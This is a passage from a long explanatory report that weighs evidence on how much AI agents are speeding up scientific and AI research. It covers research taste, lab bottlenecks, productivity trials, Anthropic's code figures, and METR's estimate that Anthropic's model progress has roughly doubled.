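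Research has been getting harder for decades, which gives this view some support. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) cites an estimate that Moore's law, the steady doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, now takes about 18 times as many researchers to sustain as it did in the 1970s. That is a little over four doublings of effort for the same rate of progress, and an uplift of 2.8 would offset one and a half of them. But the trend is weak evidence that taste is the limit, because it means that a given rate of progress takes more and more work, which agents can supply. *From AGI to ASI* leaves open whether automation will raise research output by more than the growing difficulty lowers it.

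The essay takes its claim about easy results from *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026), which compares an agent improving an algorithm to a robot picking apples. The robot takes every apple up to a certain height, including some that people had missed, and leaves the rest. A person who picked the same number might have taken some from higher up, and could keep picking. So an agent that matches a week of human work in its first run will not match two weeks if someone runs it again. Estimates of how much agents could improve well-studied algorithms in March 2026 ranged from a week's to a month's worth of professional work.

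METR (2026) similarly described the agents of July 2026 as better than people at optimisation problems when the budget was small and worse when it was large, because the returns on extra spending fell faster for agents. The comparison does not cover people assisted by agents, who METR expects would do much better than agents alone in some cases.

How difficult a result agents can reach depends on the model, so a better model can find more in an area that earlier models have already searched. The essay also makes an exception for fields such as mathematics, where machines can check results. That exception is necessary because agents proved breakdown for the Navier–Stokes equations in September 2026, which was much harder than the easy results in the field.

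### The share of the work that is new

Liang (2026) argues more generally in *The Novelty Bottleneck* that as long as some fixed share of a task is new, human effort will grow in proportion to the size of the task, however capable the agents become. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite this analysis as an earlier argument that the bottleneck moves.

Liang treats a task as a series of E decisions. A fraction ν of them are novel, meaning that the agent cannot reliably predict what the person wants, so the person has to specify each one. The person also has to check the output, correct errors and divide the task into pieces. If each of these takes a fixed amount of effort per decision, the total human effort is

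H = (ν + c_v + c_c + c_d) × E

where the three c's are the costs of checking, correcting and dividing. Better agents reduce the costs in the bracket, but a task twice as large still takes twice the effort. In Liang's simulations with 30% of decisions novel, a much more capable agent cut human effort from 0.84 units per decision to 0.36, and effort still rose in step with the size of the task.

People have to keep spending time on supervision partly because small errors add up. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete a hundred steps without a mistake in only 37% of attempts, so someone has to check its work at intervals, and longer tasks need more checks. Teams also have to spend time making everyone's output fit together. Using invented but reasonable-looking figures for this overhead, Liang calculates that agents that make each person ten times as productive reduce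 the time for a large project only from 100 units to 55, even with the best possible team size.

Under Amdahl's law, the share of research that requires novel insight limits how much agents can speed up the whole. If a tenth of scientific work is insight and agents make the rest instantaneous, research can go at most ten times faster. Liang notes that this agrees with a forecast by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that AI could compress a century of biological progress into five to ten years. The argument is therefore compatible with a dramatic acceleration.

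Liang acknowledges that the proportionality is largely built into the assumptions. It could fail if one general instruction settled many later decisions, if machines did the checking, or if agents learned during a task, so that fewer decisions were novel as it went on. Liang considers such learning the most likely way for the theory to fail.

The swarm experiment fits part of the theory badly. Gusev and Bernal Neira wrote a short statement of scope and got back material for 45 papers. They could have run the agents for twice as long without writing a longer statement. In Liang's model, "novel" means hard for the agent to predict, not new to science, so a person who will accept any correct and useful result has very little to specify, even if every result is new. The effort of checking did grow with the output, as the model predicts.

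### Time at the bench

Liang's model covers only mental effort, but physical work adds a separate delay. In *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?* (2025), Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues estimate that delay with a version of Amdahl's law that sets aside time nobody can shorten, such as the time it takes cells to grow or a tumour to develop.

Their example is a 36-month project, about the length of a doctorate, with 24 months of thinking and writing and 12 months of laboratory work. Biological processes set the length of 3 of the laboratory months, which can't be shortened. If AI makes the thinking and writing 100 times faster and the laboratory work takes as long as before, the project takes 12.2 months, about a third of the original time. If robots also make the other 9 months of laboratory work 25 times faster, it takes 3.6 months,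 and the 3 fixed months go from a twelfth of the project to more than four-fifths. For the AI of 2025, they assumed that the thinking and writing and those 9 months of laboratory work would all go twice as fast. The project would then take 19.5 months, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

They also asked eight senior biomedical researchers about projects those researchers had led, which took six years on average. Seven of the eight thought a 25-fold speed-up of laboratory work was too optimistic. One pointed out that taking blood from 200 people simply takes a certain amount of time. All eight considered the scientific community's ability to absorb new tools at least a moderate limit, but most rated human strategic direction a minor or insignificant one. Their ratings fit poorly with the view that judgement is the scarce part of research, though eight people are a very small sample.

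Self-driving laboratories are the main attempt to reduce bench time. *Benchmarking Self-Driving Labs* (2025) defines them as laboratories in which an algorithm selects the experiments and machines perform them without human intervention. The algorithm chooses each experiment based on what is already known, turns it into instructions for the equipment, and analyses the resulting data before choosing the next one.

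*The convergent laboratory* (2026) describes one search for a catalyst to help convert carbon dioxide into propylene, a raw material for plastics. Robots made the metal alloy powders and tested 30 catalysts in two hours, while a machine-learning model that people could inspect and edit guided the search. The team found a record-performing catalyst in 5 weeks and estimated that conventional work would have taken 60 weeks. The twelvefold speedup depends on that estimate, since nobody ran the conventional search.

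In another case that Hebenstreit and colleagues cite, a chemistry system that handled 16 samples at once performed 688 experiments in 8 days, about 40 times as many as a person doing one every half-day. Such systems save time mostly by running experiments in parallel and around the clock, since each reaction still takes as long as before. They therefore help most when a researcher has many similar experiments to try, and least when each experiment depends on the result of a slow one before it. They are also expensive to set up and poorly suited to exploratory work that often changes direction. Carnegie Mellon University is trying to spread the cost with a shared laboratory of more than 80 major instruments.

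Automating laboratory experiments can also shift the delay to checking the results. In 2023 the creators of A-Lab, a robotic laboratory for inorganic materials, reported that it had made dozens of new compounds. *Nature* later corrected the paper. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) argues that the result should no longer count as a settled discovery of 43 new materials. It adds that faster laboratories need more work to identify what each sample contains, establish whether the material is new and repeat the experiment elsewhere. Errors are also more serious than in software. A wrong command to a physical laboratory can damage equipment, waste scarce materials or endanger people, as *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) points out.

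Fields will therefore speed up by different amounts. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) expects the first large gains in formal and theoretical subjects, where proof assistants have already made checking much easier. Experimental fields could follow to the extent that agents can order experiments from contract laboratories, as drug companies already do. In clinical research, AI could find suitable patients sooner by searching medical records, but doctors would still have to wait to see what the drug does.

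Computers sometimes save bench time by making an experiment unnecessary. By 2020, biologists had determined the structures of about 170,000 proteins over fifty years. There are now more than 200 million predicted structures, following the success of AlphaFold 2, a specialised prediction model from Google DeepMind. Iyer's essay notes that making a protein in the laboratory is no quicker than before. Biologists use the predictions to decide which proteins are worth making.

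## The view that agents will take over judgement and checking too

If choosing experiments and checking results are skills, models may learn them much as they learned to write code. On this view, human judgement is scarce now but will not remain so. Anthropic suggests in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that research taste may be "just another AI capability" that models lack for a time and then acquire. It compares taste to explaining why a joke is funny, which models also used to do badly.

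One argument for this view is that findings that agents lack taste go out of date faster than findings that they have it. Gusev and Bernal Neira point out in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* that a limitation measured on one model is evidence only about that model on that date, whereas a measured capability lasts because later models add to it. This doesn't show how long any particular limitation will last, and they accept that the trend of improvement could stop.

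Anthropic has tried to measure how models' judgement is changing. Its staff searched sessions from early 2026 for moments when a researcher working with Claude had taken an unhelpful direction. They showed various models only the work up to that point and asked for the next step. Another Claude model, which could see how the session ended, then judged whether the model's next step was better than the researcher's. It rated Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) better in 51% of the 129 cases and Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) better in 64%.

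The human had chosen badly in all of these moments, so the figures do not show that models have better judgement than researchers. In another 127 moments, when the human's choice had been strong, the models' choices beat it only about 20% of the time. The improvement between models is more informative than either score, though it depends on a Claude model being a fair judge.

### Learning taste from outcomes

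Researchers develop taste largely by guessing what an experiment will show, running it and finding out that they were wrong. This takes years, because results arrive slowly. Someone who finished one experiment every working day for forty years would see about 10,000 results. Agents can run many experiments at once, and a developer can train one model on all the results.

Small experiments are already cheap enough to train a model's research judgement on their results. In *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026), agents proposed experiments based on recent papers about language models, and other agents carried them out. A set of five cost about $15 when a single agent designed it, so 10,000 experiments would cost about $30,000. But each experiment was limited to 45 minutes on one graphics processor. A model trained on such results might learn which small experiments are informative without learning which findings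 hold up in a system that takes months to train. Laboratories can afford few experiments of that size, and in biology each result also takes time in the lab. Notebooks from experienced researchers, and interviews with them, could supply some of the missing training data, but people usually learn more from doing research than from reading about it.

Models could also learn more from each result, though this would probably require progress on two known weaknesses. Models need many examples to learn something, and they mostly stop learning once their training ends. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who worked on the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), considers these the most plausible limits of current methods. He also thinks companies might get round them by training on the experience of all the agents they have deployed.

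Without new training, a model with mediocre taste could use longer reasoning to think of many designs, predict what each would show, and run the one whose outcome it was least sure of. Jaffe and Sherburn tested something similar by making Claude Opus 5.0 keep thinking between experiments until it had produced at least 200,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) or the current experiment had finished. The model began to write down numerical predictions and conditions for abandoning a run. It became 1.38 times as efficient with experimental computing, at a total cost 53% higher. The 95% confidence interval for the efficiency ratio runs from 0.86 to 2.18, so the extra thinking may not have improved efficiency. Even with longer reasoning, a model will still need experiments to answer open questions.

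### Training on a judge's verdicts

Better checking can also produce better research. When a program can distinguish good answers from bad ones, a developer can have a model attempt each problem many times and train it to make the successful attempts more likely. Models have improved greatly at mathematics and programming this way, using proof assistants and software tests to check the answers. If machines learn to check other kinds of work reliably, the same method should improve the agents that do that work.

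In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) applied the method to research ideas. They made about 720,000 pairs from 2.1 million papers, matched by field and year, with one paper in each pair cited much more than the other. They trained language models to pick the more cited paper from the titles and abstracts. Training raised one model's accuracy from 69.7% to 82.7%, slightly above the 81.6% of GPT-5.4, the best general model they tested. An answer counted as correct only if the model picked the more cited paper in both orders, so random guessing would score 25%. On papers from 2025, after the training data ended, the trained model scored 83.1%.

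They then used this judge to train a second model, which reads a paper and proposes follow-up ideas. The model writes a group of G ideas, and the judge compares every pair. The reward for each idea is

reward = number of other ideas it beats / (G − 1)

Four ideas make six comparisons, and an idea that beats two of the other three gets a reward of 2/3. Training then makes the model more likely to write ideas like the winners. In a separate evaluation, its ideas beat those it had produced before training. This is weaker evidence than carrying out the ideas would provide, because the training also teaches the model to produce whatever the judge overrates.

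Published benchmark results are a firmer standard than citations. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) describes training small models to predict which of two ideas scored higher. These models matched or beat leading general models. The paper suggests using them to train agents, but does not yet show how much they help in finding new ideas.

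Machines have also taken over some checking from people. An automated reviewer now checks every proposed change to Anthropic's code. When the company ran it on old changes, it found about a third of the bugs that engineers had missed and that had caused past failures of the claude.ai service.

### What the laboratories expect

Anthropic says that people are, for now, better than AI at choosing problems, knowing which results to trust and recognising dead ends. It argues that AI research can speed up greatly even if this remains true, because most progress comes from making something larger, seeing what breaks and fixing it.

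The main example for this view is a safety project from April 2026 on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score was how much of the performance gap was closed between the weak supervisor and the strong model trained on correct answers. Two researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. A group of agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing. The agents designed all their experiments, but people had chosen the problem and decided how to score it, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

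Anthropic describes three possible futures. In the first, which it thinks unlikely, progress stalls. In the second, which it expects, AI does most of the development work while people set directions and judge results. In the third, which it considers plausible, AI systems go on to build their own successors. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, put the chance that a model will fully train its successor by the end of 2028 at over 60%, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Even in the third future, where agents choose the experiments, Anthropic expects people to spend most of their effort on oversight and verification.

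In *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026), OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. People at the company still set research priorities and decide which ideas and results to pursue. High-level planning made up a minimal share of what its researchers' agents wrote, and people had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

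Both companies sell these models and have a commercial reason to expect a lot of them. But their own accounts of current practice fit the view that agents lag in judgement.

### Taste as a multiplier on computing

Better taste would ease the shortage of computing power that holds back faster coders, because well-chosen experiments yield more information per hour of computing. Jaffe and Sherburn therefore express experimental taste as a compute multiplier. A model with a multiplier of 2 reaches the best human expert's score in half the computing time. The best model they tested had a multiplier of 2.3. By Greenblatt's formula, if that advantage held across a whole laboratory, research would go 2.3^0.45, or 1.45, times as fast.

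The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses the same idea to predict when AI will reach superintelligence, which it defines as being far better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. Its model estimates when AI will do all of a laboratory's coding, when it will match the best human researcher's taste, and how fast it will improve after that. In the last stage, better coding adds little because computing power for experiments is scarce. Progress then depends on whether AI's taste improves faster than new ideas become harder to find. If it does, each doubling of the speed-up from AI takes less time than the one before, even with no extra processors. The group calls this a taste-only singularity.

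Suppose the first doubling takes a year. Five doublings take 2.8 years if each takes 0.7 times as long as the one before, and 7.4 years if each takes 1.2 times as long. In December 2025, this factor was 1.2 in the model's median case and below 1 in 38% of simulations. The forecasters had no direct measurement of how fast taste improves, so they estimated it from how quickly AI had passed through the human range on other measures.

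Jaffe and Sherburn replaced that estimate with their own trend. They compared each model's compute multiplier with its score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a measure of general ability. Since December 2025, the multiplier has doubled with every 4.6-point rise in the index, while Kokotajlo's settings from August 2026 implied a doubling about every 8 points. If the index rose 24 points, the multiplier would grow 37-fold on their trend, compared with 8-fold under Kokotajlo's settings.

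| AI Futures Model, 10,000 simulations | Kokotajlo's settings | With TasteVal's trend |
|---|---|---|
| Index points per doubling of taste | about 8 | 4.6 |
| Chance of a taste-only singularity | 51% | 88% |
| Median date of superintelligence | 2030.5 | 2028.9 |
| Chance of superintelligence before 2030 | 46% | 69% |

The earlier date depends on the trend continuing, and the trend is based on less than a year of new models. Taste would also have to improve as quickly in work on the largest models as on eight small tasks with fast, clear scores. The parts of taste that TasteVal leaves out, such as choosing the problem, would have to improve at the same rate. Jaffe and Sherburn call the result a naive extrapolation, not a forecast.

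Their measurement does not rule out the old setting, since its 95% confidence interval runs from 3.1 to 8.8 points per doubling. The recent acceleration also appears only in how quickly models reach a given score. The quality of their final results has improved more steadily.

They also put their trend into an economic model, by Tom Cunningham and colleagues, of when AI could keep speeding up its own progress. If AI directs every experiment and no research money goes to people, the speed-up sustains itself across most of the plausible range for the effect of better researchers on progress. If a third of the spending still goes to human researchers, the speed-up sustains itself only in the upper half of that range, and not at all once experiments take more than about 30% of the budget. A modest continuing need for human judgement could therefore prevent the runaway acceleration that some forecasters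 expect.

### What a score leaves out

Developers can train a model only on what they can score. No program can check whether a question was worth asking. Tong and colleagues used citations partly because rewards based on verifiable answers are hard to apply to open-ended tasks. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the score on four of their tasks, Claude Opus 5.0's compute multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. The drop is not statistically significant with so few tasks, and the comparison makes the model look worse than it should because the human experts could see their scores.

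One reply is that agents can build their own measures of progress, as researchers do. Both models in that test made their own evaluation data in almost every run, though the older model's data often predicted the real score poorly. The two models lost similar proportions of their multipliers when they had no score to follow, so there is no sign that models are improving more slowly at this kind of work.

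Another worry is that agents only recombine known methods. None of the 540 final submissions from models in TasteVal had a component that was new to the literature, but neither did any of the human experts' submissions, so the tasks may not require invention.

### Who decides what matters

The importance of a question also depends on what people value. No experiment can show whether a rare fatal disease deserves more research than a common mild one. Tong and colleagues respond that taste is more than personal preference. They draw on David Hume's view that a standard of taste can emerge from the joint verdict of qualified judges, and they treat citations as such a verdict. But citations reflect what other researchers found useful, which may not be what patients or taxpayers need. A model trained on them may also become good at predicting research fashions. *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs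 through Future Research Direction Choice* (2026) adds that predicting which work will have an impact is a different task from choosing a particular project's next direction.

Current models often propose ideas that researchers do not go on to pursue. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compares more than 90,000 proposals from six models with the work of human research communities, and finds that the models matched the communities' ideas at only 18% of the human level. In a blinded review, experts gave the lowest marks to the proposals that matched no human paper, which suggests that these were not opportunities that people had overlooked.

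People who expect agents to take over can reply that stating one's values takes little work. A funder could name the diseases that matter most and let agents choose the experiments, much as Gusev and Bernal Neira gave their agents only a short statement of scope. People would then permanently keep only a small part of research, deciding its purpose, because that decision depends more on authority than on skill.

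Kanke reports that METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, published on 19 May 2026 and covering February and March, found no evidence that any of four frontier laboratories relied on agents to set research agendas or make budget decisions. The report predates the models used in the swarm experiment, but the small share of planning in OpenAI's August data suggests that practice there had changed little. A company might keep such decisions for its staff even if an agent could make them well. Kanke suggests testing agents directly by giving them and human researchers the same research budget and comparing how they spend it.

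## How much faster research has become where it has been measured

Estimates of how much AI speeds up research differ widely, partly because they count different things. The average engineer at Anthropic adds more than 45 times as much code a day as in 2024. Scientists in a large survey say they save about seven hours a week. AI has raised the number of software releases by about 30%, and Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as they used to. All of these figures could be right, because a large increase in code can lead to a much smaller increase in finished products or scientific results.

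### Code written and work led

Activity is the easiest thing to count, and it has grown the most. Anthropic disclosed in its stock-market listing documents that Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to its codebase in September 2026. The 45-fold figure is from the same filing and covers the third quarter, according to 金融界's *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026), a Chinese financial news item. Both figures are the company's own counts. There is some reason to trust them because investors can sue over false statements in such a filing, but they don't measure the value of the code.

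For the second quarter, Anthropic had put the increase for a typical engineer at eight times. Part of the jump from 8 to 45 may come from switching to an average, which a few people who each run dozens of agents can pull far above what is typical. The jump also makes it harder to infer researcher uplift from the increase in code. At eight times, Kwa's formulas gave an uplift of just under 3 almost regardless of how easily code can replace other work, but at 45 times they give anything from 3.7 to 12.

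Anthropic has also estimated how much of its research AI directs, using a measure it proposed in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Campbell (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, reported that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development. That figure was for August 2026, and the share in February was under 1%. The estimate uses ratings by Anthropic's own models, so it depends on how a Claude model distinguishes leading a piece of work from helping with it. People supervised the work that Claude led.

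*Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) analysed more than half a million messages from 1,819 scientists on a ChatGPT plan for academic researchers. Reading and writing made up over half of the average scientist's messages, so much of this use has little to do with running experiments. After about a third of their requests, the scientists went back to the model for clarification, checking or revision. They often asked it to propose what to investigate when exploring research directions, but usually supplied the idea themselves when developing a specific question.

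### Hours saved, by scientists' own account

The broadest evidence on time saved comes from a survey of 637 researchers in the United States and Britain, reported in *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026). The paper, which Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech published in September, combines the survey with a sample of 15 million conversations with Google's Gemini. Nearly half of the scientists use AI every day, and on average they say it saves them just under seven hours a week, most of which they put back into research.

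Seven hours is 17.5% of a 40-hour week. A scientist who can do 40 hours of the old work in 33 gets through 1.21 times as much in a full week, if AI helps equally with every task. Hall points out in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that it doesn't. Scientists also spend some of the saved time checking what the AI produced, according to Campus Technology's *AI's Productivity Gains in Science Tempered by Time Spent Validating Outputs* (2026). If the scientists didn't subtract that time when they estimated their savings, they get through less than 1.21 times as much.

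About 41% of the scientists said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. Gamble (2026), in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, describes the 41% as "nearly half". Codreanu and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck is moving to physical experiments and validation. These responses fit the view that lab work still limits research, or that checking does. They are harder to reconcile with a shortage of questions, though few of the untested hypotheses may be good.

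A growing backlog can also lengthen the time from question to experiment, even when AI saves researchers hours of work. In a roughly stable queue, the average wait in years equals the number of items waiting divided by the number dealt with per year, a result known as Little's law. Suppose a laboratory has 20 untested hypotheses and tests 10 a year, so the average wait is two years. If AI helps the laboratory test 12 a year but also supplies so many new ideas that the backlog settles at 36, the average wait rises to three years, even though the laboratory is doing 20% more experiments. The longer queue does little harm if the scientists can identify the best ideas and test those first.

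The scientists also reported a shift towards safer questions. If AI speeds up safe projects but not risky ones, people will save time but may learn less.

### Why people misjudge their own speed

All the survey's figures on time are self-reports, and such reports were wrong in the best-known test of them. In early 2025, Becker, Rush and colleagues ran a randomised trial for METR with 16 programmers, described in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025). The programmers listed 246 real tasks in projects they had worked on for an average of five years, and the researchers randomly chose the tasks for which they could use AI. The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. The tasks actually took 19% longer with AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39%.

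The programmers were therefore wrong by 39 percentage points, which is more than twice the share of the week that the surveyed scientists say they save. One plausible reason is that people judge time partly by effort, and waiting for a model to write code is less tiring than writing it. People also have to imagine how long the task would have taken without the model.

The slowdown result is out of date, because the programmers mostly used a code editor with an AI assistant from early 2025, well before agents could work for hours unattended. The lesson about self-reports still applies, because people have to guess how long their work would have taken without AI.

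METR (2026) began a larger trial in August 2025 with 57 programmers, 10 of them from the original group, and more than 800 tasks. By then the main difficulty was getting people to work without AI.

| Programmers | Change in time per task with AI | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original trial, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Returning programmers, from August 2025 | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
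| New programmers, from August 2025 | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

METR considers the later figures unreliable and probably too low. Some programmers refused to take part because they would have to do half their tasks without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those who took part said they held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided any task that an agent could finish in 2 hours but would otherwise take 20. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged more people.

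For example, suppose a programmer has 100 tasks that would each take two hours by hand. AI saves 5% of the time on 70 of them and 80% on the other 30. Across all 100 tasks, it saves 55 hours out of 200, or 27.5%. If the programmer submits only the 70 tasks on which AI helps least to the trial, the measured saving will be 5%.

There is a small sign of this pattern in the data. A reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), estimated a speed-up of 6% across the whole sample and 12% for tasks on which the programmers had expected AI to help substantially. But 12% is modest, and a reanalysis can't include tasks that nobody submitted.

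Agents have also made it harder to time tasks in this kind of trial, because a programmer who starts an agent on one task and works on a second while waiting can't easily report how long the first took. Some programmers took on different tasks when they had agents, or wrote more tests and documentation, so the times with and without AI may not be for equal work.

Reports from inside the AI companies have the same weakness and give larger numbers. According to wunan, a poster on the forum LessWrong, heavy users of AI at Anthropic in late 2025 estimated their own uplift at a median of 2 and a mean above 3. Another researcher in the discussion refused to believe these figures. By November 2026, the informal figure from Anthropic's staff was about 12. METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier staff survey, which Anthropic used in February to argue that its models posed little risk of automating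 research, for its small sample, wording and coarse answer options. METR also found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". It agreed that the risk was low, but mostly because of other evidence.

### From code to finished products

A company can measure its speed by counting the work it finishes, without relying on workers' own estimates. The best studies that count finished work are about programmers, whose work is close to the execution part of computational research.

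*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., July 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm whose management had told them to double their output with AI. The number of pull requests (proposed code changes) per developer doubled. The share later reversed did not rise, so the extra changes were not obviously worse. But the developers had a target to meet, and they could have raised the count by splitting their work into smaller pull requests. Some of the changes that were not reversed may also have been unnecessary.

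Demirer, Musolff and Yang measured software releases and downloads as well as coding activity. According to an MIT Sloan article of September 2026, *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, they found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but releases by only 30%. Downloads did not rise to match. Under Kwa's simplest formula, a 2.8-fold increase in code gives a 1.67-fold increase in output if coding takes half of the working time. Releases rose by less than half of that 67% gain, which supports the view of some of Kwa's colleagues that much AI-written code has little value. The comparison is rough, because 180% is the top of a range and a single release can contain more than it used to.

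Other evidence on software supports this. Dubach reviews several studies and notes that requirements, review and testing still slow teams down. He also cites DORA, a long-running research programme on how companies deliver software, which links AI adoption to both faster delivery and less stable results.

There is no comparable, trustworthy study of scientists' finished work. In May 2025 MIT disowned a 2024 paper by one of its doctoral students, *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation*, stating that it had no confidence in the data or the research. The paper had reported that materials scientists at a large company discovered 44% more materials after they began to use an AI tool. This report therefore doesn't rely on any of the paper's findings, including the widely repeated claim that the best scientists gained most because they were better at judging the AI's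 suggestions. That claim would have been direct evidence that AI makes judgement more valuable.

### Is AI itself improving faster?

Researchers can roughly measure progress in AI research by giving each new model the same tests as the last. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR staff examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees between 12 August and 29 October 2026. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment from the companies it evaluates (Chan and Huamani, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, 2026), though it accepts free use of their models.

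The main measure is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The original index puts models and benchmarks on one scale, so that models can be compared even if they took different tests. Each model gets a capability C, each benchmark gets a difficulty D and a steepness a, and the index chooses the values that best fit all the known scores under the formula

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

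A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. With a steepness of 1, one more unit of capability raises that to 73%. A model already four units above the difficulty scores 98.2%, and one more unit adds only about a percentage point. An index therefore becomes imprecise when models have nearly mastered the tests it is built on, which METR warns is increasingly the case for Anthropic's benchmarks.

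METR found that scores on AECI have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). Other reasonable ways of analysing the same data give factors between 1.1 and 2.9. METR's overall estimate is a factor of about 2 for well-specified tasks, though it would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3.

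Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that an earlier estimate of about 1.7 rose to 1.9 once recent unreleased internal models were included, and that someone who looked only at public models could still argue that there had been one jump and no lasting change of pace. Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR dated each model by the day most of Anthropic's staff could use it. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models and worked from Anthropic's records of their scores.

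When METR included models from all developers, the factor fell to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated how good its models were, which would make the later rise look too steep, or that other companies may tune their models more closely to the benchmarks. A third possibility is that other companies have sped up less.

The estimate also depends on the baseline. Epoch AI, the research group behind the original index, had earlier found that after a one-off jump, models trained to reason at length before answering improved two to three times as fast as other models. These models arrived in the middle of METR's baseline period. The slower months before them lower the baseline, which makes recent progress look faster by comparison, while the jump raises the baseline. METR lists an unusually slow historical rate among the reasons its estimate could be too high.

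METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. If that means 80% of the extra pace, other causes alone would have raised the pace by 20%, and AI would account for the rest of the doubling. METR is confident that faster growth in training computing did not cause the acceleration, but it thinks that causes other than AI played a part when it began in late 2025. It also reports that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, although researchers saw "signs of life", so people were still involved in that work while the pace doubled.

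*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR saw no obvious obstacle to the acceleration continuing over the next year. If human judgement were already limiting AI research at Anthropic, there would probably be some sign of it. But Anthropic removed the details about bottlenecks from the public version, so outsiders can't tell how closely METR looked at judgement or what it saw.

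The redactions also covered most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including estimates of how fast Anthropic's methods were improving. Anthropic could remove any non-public information, and it said this information could speed up other developers. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers can therefore check the reasoning about the index, but have to rely on METR for the rest.

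Anthropic's statements had been more cautious. In August it reported publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, but by less than a factor of 2. A confidential version of that report gave a central estimate just under 2 and called a higher figure plausible, according to Brinsa. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that the models of mid-July had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026) reported that at the start of November Anthropic was telling investors it might soon reach its threshold for dramatically accelerated progress. A week later Anthropic said it had reached that threshold, citing its overall rate of progress and what it expected from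 future models.

### How much faster the researchers must be working

A given speedup in AI progress implies a larger one for individual researchers, because their work is only one input to that progress. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) infers the researchers' speedup from METR's factor of 2. She works at METR but took no part in its assessment.

Models improve because developers train them with more computing power and because researchers find better methods. If only the methods are advancing faster, they must advance more than twice as fast to double the overall rate of improvement. If finding methods depends equally on researchers' work and on computing power for experiments, and that computing power stays the same, the uplift to researchers' work must be the square of the speed-up in methods. Cotra arrives at an uplift of 4 to 9, then raises it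 to about 10 because the easy improvements run out sooner when research goes faster.

The table repeats the first steps of this calculation for the range of speed-ups that METR considers possible. The figures are based on Greenblatt's assumption that a third of past progress came from more computing power for training, and on the further assumption that faster researchers caused all of the acceleration. The last column uses Greenblatt's exponents, which give researchers' work slightly more weight than computing power.

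| AI progress | Progress in methods | Uplift if people and computing count equally | Uplift with Greenblatt's exponents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times as fast | 1.45 times | 2.1 | 2.0 |
| 1.4 times | 1.6 times | 2.6 | 2.4 |
| 2 times | 2.5 times | 6.3 | 5.3 |
| 3 times | 4 times | 16 | 12 |

METR's uncertainty about progress therefore becomes a much larger uncertainty about people's productivity. The rows with low figures agree with Kwa's central estimate of 2.5, which he based on the code written in the second quarter. The bottom row agrees with self-reports from Anthropic's staff. Cotra finds it reassuring that her figure of 10 is close to their 12, but given the 2025 trial, agreement with self-reports adds little support. The calculation also doesn't account for the fifth of the acceleration that METR attributes to other causes.

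An uplift of 10, if correct, would seriously undermine the view that faster execution does little for research. Under Amdahl's law, a researcher can work ten times as fast only if the part that AI doesn't help with took less than a tenth of the original time. Either AI would have to be helping with design and interpretation as well as coding, or people would have to be gaining much more from faster coding than the law allows. An uplift of 2 could come from help with coding alone.

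### A different answer from Google DeepMind

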